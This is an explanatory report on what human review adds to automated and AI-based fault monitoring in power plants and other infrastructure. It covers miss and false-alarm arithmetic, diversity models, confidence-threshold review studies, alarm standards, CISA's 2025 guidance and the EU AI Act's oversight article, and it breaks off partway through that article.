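# Human Review of Automated Monitoring in High-Stakes Infrastructure

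## Automated monitors, human reviewers and the two benefits claimed for manual review

Power plants, electricity grids, railways, pipelines and computer networks depend on software to detect problems. An *automated monitor* is any software, from a fixed threshold to an AI model, that checks data or reports and flags what looks abnormal. People usually do some *manual review* as well, examining data, reports or equipment that an automated monitor also checks. This takes skilled workers' time, so operators and regulators have to ask what it adds to automated monitoring.

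Mahanyele and Vinyard (2025), in *Early warning of increased vibration on a boiler feed pump*, describe a problem detected by software at a coal-fired power station. The pump forces high-pressure water into the boiler, and its failure can halt generation. A software model compared the pump's readings with predicted values and sent an alert. Vibration at the inlet bearing had risen from 32 to 37 micrometres, and the water leaking off the mechanical seal had warmed by 6 degrees Celsius. An engineer at GE Vernova, which sells the software, opened a case and put it in the weekly report for discussion with the customer. The station's maintenance team planned inspections and then an outage, and replaced the seal. Both readings returned to the predicted values.

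Mahanyele and Vinyard work for GE Vernova and their account is promotional, but it is clear about who did what. The software detected the change, and people decided that five micrometres was enough to act on and chose when to shut the pump down. Nobody found a fault that the software had missed, and if the software and the engineers had both missed a second fault, nobody could have reported it.

### What an automated monitor does

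The simplest monitor is a threshold. In an example from *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of language models on maintenance decisions, an engineer writes a rule such as "temperature above 80°F". Whenever a reading meets that condition, an operator receives an alert and must decide what to inspect. Al Rashdan, Griffel and colleagues (2019), in *Subtle Process-Anomalies Detection Using Machine-Learning Methods*, point out that a fixed limit cannot catch abnormal behaviour inside the permitted range and raises an alarm when normal behaviour crosses the limit.

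Faults can be serious even when readings stay inside the range. *Seeing Failures Before They Happen*, by Gündoğdu, Çelik and colleagues, describes a pump at the Tufanbeyli power plant in Turkey whose bearing slowly warmed to around 82°C while its vibration and motor current stayed normal and the conventional alarms did not go off. A new early-warning layer, which flags a reading as soon as it starts to drift, detected overheating on pumps in two units. Investigators then found that the automatic order to lubricate the bearings had never gone out. On one pump, the counter of running hours had frozen, so the maintenance system treated the pump as idle.

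Learned anomaly detection replaces the fixed limit with a prediction. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, give the principle: an algorithm uses sensor data to estimate how a fault-free component would behave, and compares the estimate with the actual measurements. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built a worked example for the recirculation pumps of a simulated reactor. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor*, ran the simulator for about four hours of normal full-power operation and recorded seven readings every second: reactor power, plus the flow and two seal pressures of each of two pumps. They cut the record into short overlapping windows. An autoencoder, a type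 of neural network, then learned to squeeze each window into a smaller set of numbers and to rebuild the original from them. Since it practises only on normal data, it rebuilds normal windows well and unfamiliar ones badly. The measure of how badly is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the xᵢ are the N actual values and the x̂ᵢ are the network's reconstructions. The monitor raises a flag when the error passes a chosen limit.

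Someone still has to set a threshold, now on the network's error. Villarreal and colleagues started with the largest error the network had made on normal data, but ordinary random variation could trigger an alarm at that limit, so they doubled it. A higher limit reduces false alarms, but it also makes small faults easier to miss because they produce small errors.

Learned monitors miss some faults wherever the alarm limit is set. When Villarreal and colleagues added a leaking heat exchanger tube to their tests, performance dropped because the seven readings did not capture the leak. Al Rashdan and colleagues found a different problem when they ran a learned model over archived readings from Cooper Nuclear Station, a US plant where two cooling fans had failed fifteen days apart in May 2018. The model's predictions diverged from the readings eight days before one fan broke, but it missed the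 other failure because it had not been trained on the plant running with three fans instead of four.

Newer systems use AI agents to do more than flag problems. An AI agent is software built around a model, often a large language model, that can call tools, take several steps and act on what it finds. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial agents, includes tools to read sensor histories, look up how a machine tends to fail, link an anomaly to a failure code and recommend a work order. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that combines manufacturers' alerts, anomalies detected by machine learning and engineers' work orders. The agents in *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, include robots and drones that plan their own routes through substations and chemical plants, read meters, look for leaks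 and write inspection reports.

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) outlines agents that rank alarms by urgency, discard redundant ones and write the maintenance reports for repetitive cable and sensor faults. The agents would take over report writing only after field tests in which analysts check the reports. An engineer reviewing the agents' output would read an account of the evidence instead of the evidence itself, and would never see an alarm that the agents had wrongly discarded.

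Where the AI sits matters too. Engineers commonly sort an industrial control system into levels, a scheme known as the Purdue Model, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies abroad, gives AI uses for each:

- Level 0, sensors and actuators: the devices supply data for training models or for spotting large deviations.
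- Level 1, local controllers: small pre-trained models detect anomalies on the spot, balance loads or hold a safe state.
- Level 2, supervision of a single process: models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators.
- Level 3, supervision of a whole site: models predict maintenance needs from stored data and make recommendations to operators.
- Levels 4 and 5, business networks: language models and agents streamline workflows, and other AI searches plant and office data together for threats.

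People have time to discuss a level 3 maintenance forecast, but a level 1 controller may have acted before anyone looks, in which case the reviewer can only examine what it did.

Regulators are still finding out how much automated monitoring utilities already use. On 17 September 2026, New York opened an inquiry into AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and state what kind of model they use, and lists inspections and outage management among the existing uses.

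### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A *miss* is a real fault that a checker, human or automated, does not flag. A *false alarm* is a flag where there is no fault. What a given rate of either means in practice depends on the *base rate*, the share of all checked cases that contain a real fault. Take an invented monitor that checks 10,000 cases, 20 of them faulty:

| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
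|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 100 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,880 | 9,884 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 0.2%, or 20 faults in 10,000 cases. The monitor misses 4 of the 20 faults and raises a false alarm on about 1% of the healthy cases, so only 16 of its 116 flags are real, about one in seven. A reviewer who reads the unflagged cases would find only one fault in every 2,471. If faults were ten times as common and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 160 of its 258 flags would be real.

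In a working plant, nobody would know that the number of missed faults was 4. Staff learn of a miss only when the fault shows itself some other way, and until then the case is counted as healthy. Researchers get round this with *seeded faults*, known faults that they place in the work to measure or train the people or software checking it.

Counting misses also requires deciding how early a monitor must flag a fault. Turbomachinery International's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Anomaly Detection in Rotating Machinery* describes a turbine whose vibration rose steadily. The operator did not notice, the next scheduled vibration round was a month away, and the fixed alarms did not go off until the machine shut itself down while warming up. The protection eventually worked, so whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the monitor had to flag the fault before the damage or only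 before something worse.

### Four jobs that go by the name of human review

Only some of what people call human review can turn up a miss.

The GE Vernova engineer was judging a flag, which means deciding whether it is real and what to do about it. A reviewer in that role would see the 116 flagged cases in the table above but none of the 4 misses. Better tools help with this work. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how University of Bristol researchers added explanatory software to their attack detectors for a water-treatment test plant, to help operators understand what caused each flag. Judging flags removes false alarms, but it can also lose a real fault if the reviewer dismisses it. It recovers a miss only by luck, when someone looking into one problem finds another, as happened at Tufanbeyli, where a flag about a hot bearing led people to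 a frozen counter.

Reviewers can look for problems the monitor missed by re-examining all or a sample of the cases it did not flag. Anyone who plotted the turbine data could have seen the steady climb. But the reviewer has the same data as the monitor, so neither can detect a fault that no sensor responds to. Al Rashdan and colleagues add that people cannot follow correlations among more than a few variables, and that nuclear operators have so many duties that they tend to react to alarms instead of looking for small early signs.

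The reviewer usually also knows that the monitor has raised no alert. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* means following the system's output, or its lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Either would cause the reviewer to find fewer problems than they would without the monitor.

Field verification sends a person to the equipment, where they can find faults that automated monitoring missed and that appear in no data. EPRI Journal's *EPRI Quick Guides Drive Smarter Maintenance in Nuclear Plants* (2018) gives the example of a weld that cracked because of a manufacturing defect, which still takes a human inspector to detect. Nuclear operators can find such faults on their regular rounds, which they walk whether or not an alarm has sounded, but an inspector who visits only flagged equipment is just checking flags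 in person. Some equipment is also out of reach, such as the Cooper fans, which were inside the containment structure around the reactor vessel.

Meetings in which several teams review the week's reports are harder to classify. Nuclear plants have a formal version, in which staff screen *condition reports*, written records of possible problems, for importance. If the agenda consists only of flags, the teams can only judge those flags again. If they also bring their own observations, they can find a problem the monitor missed by combining facts that seemed harmless separately. At a plant like Tufanbeyli, one team might know that a bearing runs warm and another that no lubrication order has come through for weeks. But each extra person also gives the others a reason to leave the careful reading to someone else. Psychologists call this reduced effort on shared tasks *social loafing*.

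### Two benefits that need separate evidence

People who defend manual review tend to claim both that it corrects the AI's errors and that it keeps people trained for an emergency. CISA and its partner agencies make both claims about human oversight in a single bullet point.

The *detection benefit* consists of the faults that human review catches and the automated monitor alone would have missed. A fault that both flag in time adds nothing to it. Measuring it therefore requires comparing the monitor alone with the monitor plus a reviewer, on cases where the correct answer is known. A short formula then gives the number of added detections. The reviewer also has to be compared with additional software. At Tufanbeyli, a second layer of software caught what the older alarms had missed, and a monthly statistical screening there now compares roughly 2,000 measurements with their own history.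 The Bristol researchers recommend running two detectors together, since each flagged attacks that the other did not. If more software would find the same faults for less money, the reviewer's detections do not justify the expense of a reviewer.

The *competence benefit* is the skill people keep by reviewing regularly, whatever they find. A year of reviews that turns up nothing has no detection benefit, but it might still leave a crew able to cope when the software fails. Weekly review gives people practice at reading reports, and it is an open question whether that keeps them able to diagnose a pump on the spot or run a plant by hand. To find out, researchers have to compare reviewers with similar people who did not review, testing both groups without the software after months or years. Deliberate practice, such as simulator sessions or drills on seeded faults, might preserve the same skill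 in fewer hours.

The two claims are easy to confuse because reviewers who lose their skill eventually detect fewer faults. A reviewer who has forgotten what a failing bearing looks like will not spot one in the data the monitor did not flag. A short trial would not show this decline. If its reviewers learned the work before the monitor was introduced, the trial probably measures the detection benefit at its highest.

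The two claimed benefits also require different review designs. For detection, reviewers should spend their time where the monitor is weakest. For competence, they need regular, varied work with enough faults to learn from. They will learn little from a search that yields one fault in 2,471 cases unless someone adds known faults to it.

Accountability is a third reason for review. CISA and its partners state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." A company could accept that its reviewers add no detections and still want a named engineer to approve the decision to keep a pump running, so that a regulator or an injured worker has someone to question. The value of this depends on the law and on what an operator owes the public, so it can't be determined from detection figures alone. Those figures are still relevant, because an engineer who had no realistic way of seeing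 the fault is there mainly to take the blame.

The evidence comes from very different kinds of studies and records. In laboratory experiments on people who supervise automation, alone or with others, researchers plant the faults and can count every miss, but the sessions are short and nobody is in danger. Tests of trained inspectors and inspection software on known flaws are closer to the real work. Condition reports document what teams at nuclear plants screen from day to day, but there is no matching list of what they let through. Field trials on railways and in breast screening, where people check less than before, come closest to the choice an operator faces, but serious faults are so rare that a trial can easily be too small to detect a change. Incident records contain real misses, but only those that came to light. The direct evidence on competence comes from studies of skill loss,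 which have to follow people long enough for a skill to fade.

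## Calculating what a human check adds to an automated one

The number of faults that review adds is a simple product. Suppose a site handles N cases and a share b of them, the base rate, contain a real fault. That makes N × b faults. The monitor flags a share d of those faults, its *detection rate*, and misses N × b × (1 − d). If a person then examines the unflagged cases and catches a share h of the faults among them, review adds

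added detections = N × b × (1 − d) × h

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 reports with 50 faults (b = 0.5%), a monitor with d = 0.9 flags 45 faults and misses 5. Human review catches, on average, 3 of the missed faults if h = 0.6 and 1 if h = 0.2. At h = 0.2, review would catch none of them in about one such batch in three.

Review time depends on the number of reports, however few faults they contain. At 5 minutes each, 10,000 reports take about 833 hours, or 278 hours per added catch if h is 0.6 and 833 hours if it is 0.2. Five minutes is a realistic pace for a narrow check of a paper file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation of error checks in the main US food-assistance programme, cites a state where experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check only a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for broader checks. At 7.5 minutes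 each, the 10,000 reports would take 1,250 hours, so the broader check would have to raise h by half to keep the hours per added catch the same.

With a better monitor, reviewers spend more time per fault they catch. If d rises to 0.98, the monitor misses one fault instead of five, and reviewers catch at most 0.6 faults on average in the same 833 hours. The review could still be worthwhile if the fault would wreck a turbine.

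### Why h is not the person's overall detection rate

The value of h is the share of the monitor's missed faults that a reviewer catches, so it should be measured on those faults, not on a mixed set. If the monitor misses 5 of 50 faults, a reviewer who catches 30 of the 50 might catch all 5 of those misses or none of them, so h could be anywhere from 0 to 1 rather than 0.6.

The usual worry is that the same faults are hard for both. Suppose that 40 of the 50 faults are easy and 10 are hard:

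| | Faults | Monitor catches | Person working alone catches | Monitor misses | Person catches among those misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

The person catches 60% of all faults but only 20% of the hard ones. Every fault the monitor missed is hard, so h is 0.2.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the general result for methods of finding faults in programs. They gave each possible fault i a difficulty for method A, written θA(i), which is the probability that A fails to find it, and likewise θB(i) for method B. They assumed that on any one given fault the two methods succeed or fail independently. Averaged over all the faults that might turn up,

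P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. In the table, 4 of the 50 faults (8%) get past both the monitor and the person. Multiplying their separate miss rates, 10% and 40%, gives 4%. The covariance is the other 4 percentage points, or two faults.

If the same method runs twice, the covariance becomes the variance of θA, which cannot be negative. On average, the second pass therefore never does better than it would if its misses were independent of the first's, and it does worse unless every fault is equally hard for the method to find. A reviewer who reads the same trend lines as the monitor and applies much the same rules is close to running the monitor a second time.

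The covariance can also be negative, when each method is strong where the other is weak, and h is then higher than the person's overall rate. An inspector who can spot a cracked weld that no sensor responds to may have a high h despite a mediocre overall record. This is a reason to give reviewers different evidence from the monitor's. The same reasoning applies to a second piece of software, which has its own h. Littlewood and colleagues also showed that the argument holds when each fault is weighted in proportion to the failures it causes, which matters because a method can be good at finding small faults but poor at finding damaging ones.

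Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to a person working with a machine. Their case was a tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They began with a model in which reader and tool search separately, so that the covariance formula applies, and then gave it up, because they could not assume that the tool's marks leave the reader's own search unaffected. Their replacement needs no such assumption:

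P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability that the person fails given that the machine fails is 1 − h, which includes any effect a missing mark has on the reader.

So h depends on the working procedure as well as on the person's skill. The tool's designers intended readers to study the films unaided before looking at the marks. Looking at both together is faster, but the marks may bias the reader. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They warn that such aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may not show it. If a plant measures h on people who have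 not seen the monitor's output, the figure may be too high for the same people once they know that the monitor has flagged nothing.

### When reviewers can also dismiss flags

The calculation so far covers only the catches that reviewers add. In most workplaces, reviewers also judge the monitor's flags, and they get some of those judgments wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that overseers can introduce errors as well as overlook them.

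Suppose that reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the 45 correct flags. That loses 2.25 faults on average. With h = 0.6, the net effect of review falls from +3 to +0.75. With h = 0.2 it falls from +1 to −1.25, and the site would have caught more faults by acting on every flag. If w is the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss,

net added detections = N × b × [(1 − d) × h − d × w]

If the monitor catches 90% of real problems (d = 0.9) and reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of its correct flags (w = 5%), reviewers must catch 45% of the problems it misses (h = 0.45) for review to break even. With the same w, they must catch 95% of the misses when d = 0.95. When d = 0.99, no reviewer could break even, because the monitor misses so few problems that catching all of them wouldn't make up for the correct flags dismissed. Reviewers who do no net harm with a mediocre monitor can therefore do net harm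 with a good one, even if they are no worse at the job.

This comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers. Without them, a site would act on every flag, including false ones, and shutting down a healthy pump costs money and carries its own risks. A site might reasonably accept missing 2.25 real faults to avoid many false alarms. It could also let reviewers add flags freely but require the equipment to be inspected before they cancel one.

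Most flags are false when faults are rare, as in the earlier table of 10,000 cases. If the monitor flags a share f of the healthy cases, then

share of flags that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With f = 1%, only 45 of the roughly 145 flags in this example are real, or 31%, because healthy reports outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1. If faults were ten times rarer, the share would drop to about 4%. Reviewers would then be right to dismiss most flags, but that habit would likely lead them to dismiss some real faults too, so w probably rises as b falls.

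Better precision is possible but hard to achieve. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be real. To match that, the monitor in the example could raise false alarms on only about 11 of the 9,950 healthy reports.

### Why checking only the flags cannot repair a miss

Reviewers who read only the flagged reports never see the 5 misses, so h is zero no matter how many reviewers there are or how careful they are.

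The food-assistance simulation gives an idea of how much this can matter when errors are common. Under a 2025 law, US states will have to pay part of the benefit bill if wrong payments reach 6% of the total. Chohlas-Wood used federal audit data to simulate three ways of checking cases before payment. Reviewers could check only the discrepancies that an AI had flagged, search the cases that a statistical model ranked as risky, or check the flags and then search unflagged cases in order of risk. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, checking flags alone brought 19 below 6%, the risk-ranked search brought 25 below, and the combination brought 26 below.

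In Massachusetts, the simulated reviewers ran out of useful flags before they reached the target. The imagined AI compares the documents in a file with one another and with the rules, so it cannot flag wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Flags still saved time. Where both methods reached the target, the risk-ranked search typically took about seven times as long as the combination.

The combination also had a gap, because reviewers of a flagged case checked the flag and did not search the rest of the file. This was one reason the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. A maintenance team that closes a report after confirming the flagged fault could miss a second one in the same way.

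All of these results depend on assumed detection rates. Chohlas-Wood's AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, reviewers correct 80% of the real errors behind the flags they check, and an ordinary search of one part of a file succeeds half the time. Changing the assumption about which kinds of error leave a trace changes the figure of 19 to between 14 and 27. Searching unflagged files is also much more productive under these assumptions than in the example of the 10,000 reports, where only about one unflagged report in 2,000 contains a fault.

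### Measuring the misses

To learn how many faults a monitor misses, somebody has to thoroughly examine cases it did not flag. In the food-assistance programme, state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, review the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. This produces useful error rates because payment errors are frequent and the auditors go beyond the original file.

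Rare faults are much harder to measure this way. Suppose inspectors examine a random sample of 300 unflagged reports and find no faults. If the true fault rate among unflagged reports is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 1%, so the inspectors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean cases is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

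In the example, the unflagged reports contain 5 faults in roughly 9,855, a rate of 0.05%. The upper limit from the clean sample is 1%, twenty times higher. At that rate, the monitor would miss about 99 faults and catch 31% of all faults instead of 90%. If the monitor were as good as assumed, the sample would come back clean about 86% of the time, so a clean result adds little information.

Lowering the limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 clean reports, or 500 hours at 5 minutes each, even if the inspectors overlook nothing. If they find only one in five of the faults that the monitor misses, 300 clean reports are consistent with a rate of about 5%.

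Seeded faults take less work because the testers know where every fault is. They can also serve as training for the reviewers. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 seeded faults, the 95% range for d is roughly 82% to 95%. The estimate of h is much less precise because it uses only the 10 faults that the monitor missed. If a reviewer finds 6 of them, the 95% range for h is about 26% to 88%. Testers can narrow this range by seeding more faults or by choosing faults that the monitor is known to miss, but the second option measures h only on the hard cases they chose.

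Seeded faults may also differ from real ones. Littlewood and colleagues' proof averages over faults in the proportions in which they actually occur, but seeding replaces that mix with the faults a tester thought of. Testers probably invent the kinds of faults they already know how to look for, which would make both d and h look better than they are.

Trials also differ from routine operation in how often faults appear. Strigini and colleagues note that a trial of the mammography tool used a far higher proportion of cancers than the screened population, where the rate is under 1%. This kept the trial reasonably short, but it may have changed how the readers performed. A reviewer is likely to read more attentively when one report in ten contains a seeded fault than when one in 2,000 contains a real one.

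### How much review a reliability target requires

People could review only the cases on which the AI is unsure. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much human review this would take for 16 AI systems. READY is their procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use, and with how much human review. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, gave each system 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence was above a chosen threshold, the verdict stood; otherwise, the case went to a human reviewer.

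The reliability R of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × r

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and r is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system needed more than an estimate of R above 76%. The lower end of its statistical range had to reach 76% too.

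Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, with 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts correct. But to meet the same target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also had higher estimated reliability after review, at 85.6% compared with 82.8%.

The difference came from how well each model's stated confidence separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. A confidence threshold therefore removed more of Sonnet 5's errors. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were correct, against 78% for GPT-5.4. The other 16% or so of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts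 were wrong but had too high a stated confidence to be sent to a reviewer.

Comparing systems at a single target can be misleading, though. Some systems give only a few confidence values, so the threshold can move only in large jumps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had more informative confidence figures than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy on the cases used to set the thresholds. Yet it needed human review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

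The weak point in this calculation is r, the share of cases that human reviewers get right, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% without measuring it. If r is 80%, people must review 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's. If reviewers are perfect, those shares fall to 27.2% and 25.6%, and the gap between the models almost disappears. The assumption is also least safe for the cases that matter most here, those the AI is unsure about, because they may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that r may change depending on which cases the threshold selects.

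### The values that theory cannot supply

The food-assistance simulation, the READY calculation and the worked example all rely on assumptions about reviewers. In the worked example, when reviewers could dismiss flags, changing the assumed value from 0.2 to 0.6 changed the sign of the answer.

The person's overall detection rate could be used for h if the person and the machine failed independently. But *Modeling software design diversity*, a survey of work on running several versions of a program side by side, reports that independence of failures has proved untenable there, so engineers have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard. Strigini and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could feasibly estimate the covariance for a person and a machine.

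The real values of d and h both depend on which faults a plant has and what its sensors respond to. The value of h also depends on what the reviewer can inspect, how long they have, and whether they know that the monitor raised no flag. A figure measured on radiologists reading films or auditors reviewing benefit files can't be assumed to hold for an engineer reading pump reports.

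## How organisations and rules arrange human supervision

An organisation decides what its reviewers can inspect, how long they have and whether they see the monitor's output before making their own assessment. Regulators increasingly influence these decisions. US railways, for instance, have needed federal waivers to replace some visual track inspections with automated ones. Laws, standards and official guidance contain requirements and recommendations, but they are not evidence that the resulting arrangements catch faults.

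### Five common arrangements

| Arrangement | What people see | Who may overrule the software | Where a miss could surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A proposed action and the reasons for it | The approver, before anything happens | In data the approver consults beyond the proposal |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Live displays while the software acts | The operator on duty | In readings that reach the operator independently of the software |
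| Tiered escalation | First tier: all alerts. Higher tiers: what the tier below passes up | Each tier, for the alerts it receives | In searches that staff start without an alert |
| Sampled audit | Full records of some past decisions | Auditors, usually after the decision has taken effect | In sampled cases that the software passed as normal |
| Scheduled review across teams | Summaries, trends and each team's own observations | The group or its chair | In observations that look harmless until teams combine them |

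In the first arrangement, the software proposes an action, such as a work order, and a named person must approve, edit or reject it before a crew or the software can carry it out. This guards against wrong actions but not against missed faults, because the software proposes nothing for the person to review when it misses a fault.

When the software acts on its own, a person watches and can stop it or take over. This requires a process slow enough for the person to notice a problem and respond. Whether they notice also depends on what the screen shows. A grid operator might notice a fault that the AI has missed if the screen shows the frequency and line loads, but probably won't if it shows only the AI's status.

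Control room operators escalate problems step by step. An operator acknowledges an alarm, tries the written procedure and calls a supervisor or specialist if it doesn't work. Security operations centres, the teams that watch computer networks for intrusions, often have formal tiers. First-tier analysts sort the alerts and close those that look harmless, second-tier analysts investigate the rest, and the most senior staff handle serious incidents and hunt for intruders who have set off no alert. This hunting is the only step that can find intrusions the monitor missed. Analysts can also mistakenly dismiss real intrusions that the monitor flagged. If each of the first two tiers passes on 90% of the real intrusions it receives, only 81% reach the third.

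Auditors take a sample of past decisions, examine the full record of each and compare their own verdict with the software's. If the sample includes unflagged cases, as in the US food-assistance programme, an audit can estimate how many cases the software misses, but it catches few of them. In the earlier batch of 10,000 reports, where the monitor missed five faults, auditors who drew 5% of the unflagged reports would find an average of one missed fault in every four such audits.

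In a scheduled review, such as the screening of condition reports at nuclear plants, several teams go through a shared list, compare what they know and give each open problem an owner and a deadline. Other meetings review the monitoring system rather than the equipment. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that operators, vendors and governance boards meet regularly to discuss how well an AI system is performing. Participants might notice that the same model missed three recent failures, but only after those failures had happened.

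### Alarm standards and the operator's workload

All of these arrangements work badly if people receive more alarms than they can handle. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. Two widely used documents set out how to prevent this: EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Neither is a law, but safety regulators treat both as good practice.

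ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that alerts an operator to an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm. A team of engineers and operators reviews each proposed alarm in a process called *rationalisation*. They record its likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is. They then set the alarm's limit and priority, or remove it. Plants commonly aim for about 80% low-priority, 15% medium-priority and 5% high-priority alarms, so that high-priority ones stand out.

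The standard also gives targets for one operator's alarm load. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable, and about twice that is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. EEMUA 191 has similar figures for normal running. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, it treats fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. These figures are based largely on industry surveys and experience, so they are more useful as warning signs than as proof that an operator below the limit will catch everything.

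Learned monitors can use up this allowance quickly. A monitor that checks 1,000 machines every hour and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones would produce about ten false alarms an hour, when the acceptable average for alarms of every kind is about six. The plant could send early warnings to an engineer who has days to consider them instead of to the control room, as happened with the boiler feed pump described earlier. It would then not have to raise the monitor's threshold and miss more small faults. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and could lead to further human error, and they advise owners to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of real problems.

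An alarm standard limits how many alarms an operator has to respond to, but it does not require anyone to examine equipment that has raised no alarm. A plant could therefore meet every target even if its monitor missed half the equipment faults, and the targets would be easier to meet because missed faults raise no alarms.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the United States and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published voluntary guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but owners can also apply it to older automation.

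The agencies describe two dangers of relying on AI. Operators may miss critical safety information because the AI missed it, and they may lose the manual skills they need when the AI or the wider system fails. The first would make human review less effective at detecting problems, and the second would make it less effective at keeping operators competent. The agencies also warn that staff may misread an AI's output or not know how to troubleshoot it. They cite no studies for these warnings, so the guidance is evidence that nine agencies consider the risks serious, but not of how large the risks are.

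The guidance recommends training, written procedures for both normal work and incidents, and AI outputs that come with an explanation. It also recommends teaching staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. This is probably the most useful of these measures for finding problems the AI has missed, because it gives staff different evidence from the AI's. But they would have to check equipment the AI has not flagged as well as equipment it has, and the guidance sets no schedule for these checks.

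The agencies are more restrictive about control. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If an AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, the agencies want a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the plant to trigger human intervention. They acknowledge that a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

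The agencies also call for owners to plan for the AI to fail, with thresholds below which a plant stops using it, procedures for bypassing or replacing it, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. A manual fallback works only if somebody still knows how to run the equipment by hand, a skill the agencies fear AI will erode. Conventional automation is safer in this respect, if the plant has kept it working.

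A fictional example in the guidance shows how a plan can easily overlook missed failures. A company is considering AI that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment requires reliable detection and rare false alarms, but the only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. Its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. A missed failure would eventually show up in the downtime figure, but the assessment has no measure of how many faults the AI misses before they cause an outage, or of whether the maintenance crew can still find faults without it.

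### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does impose legal duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and it is meant for risks that remain after other safeguards. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to it must be able to:

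- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
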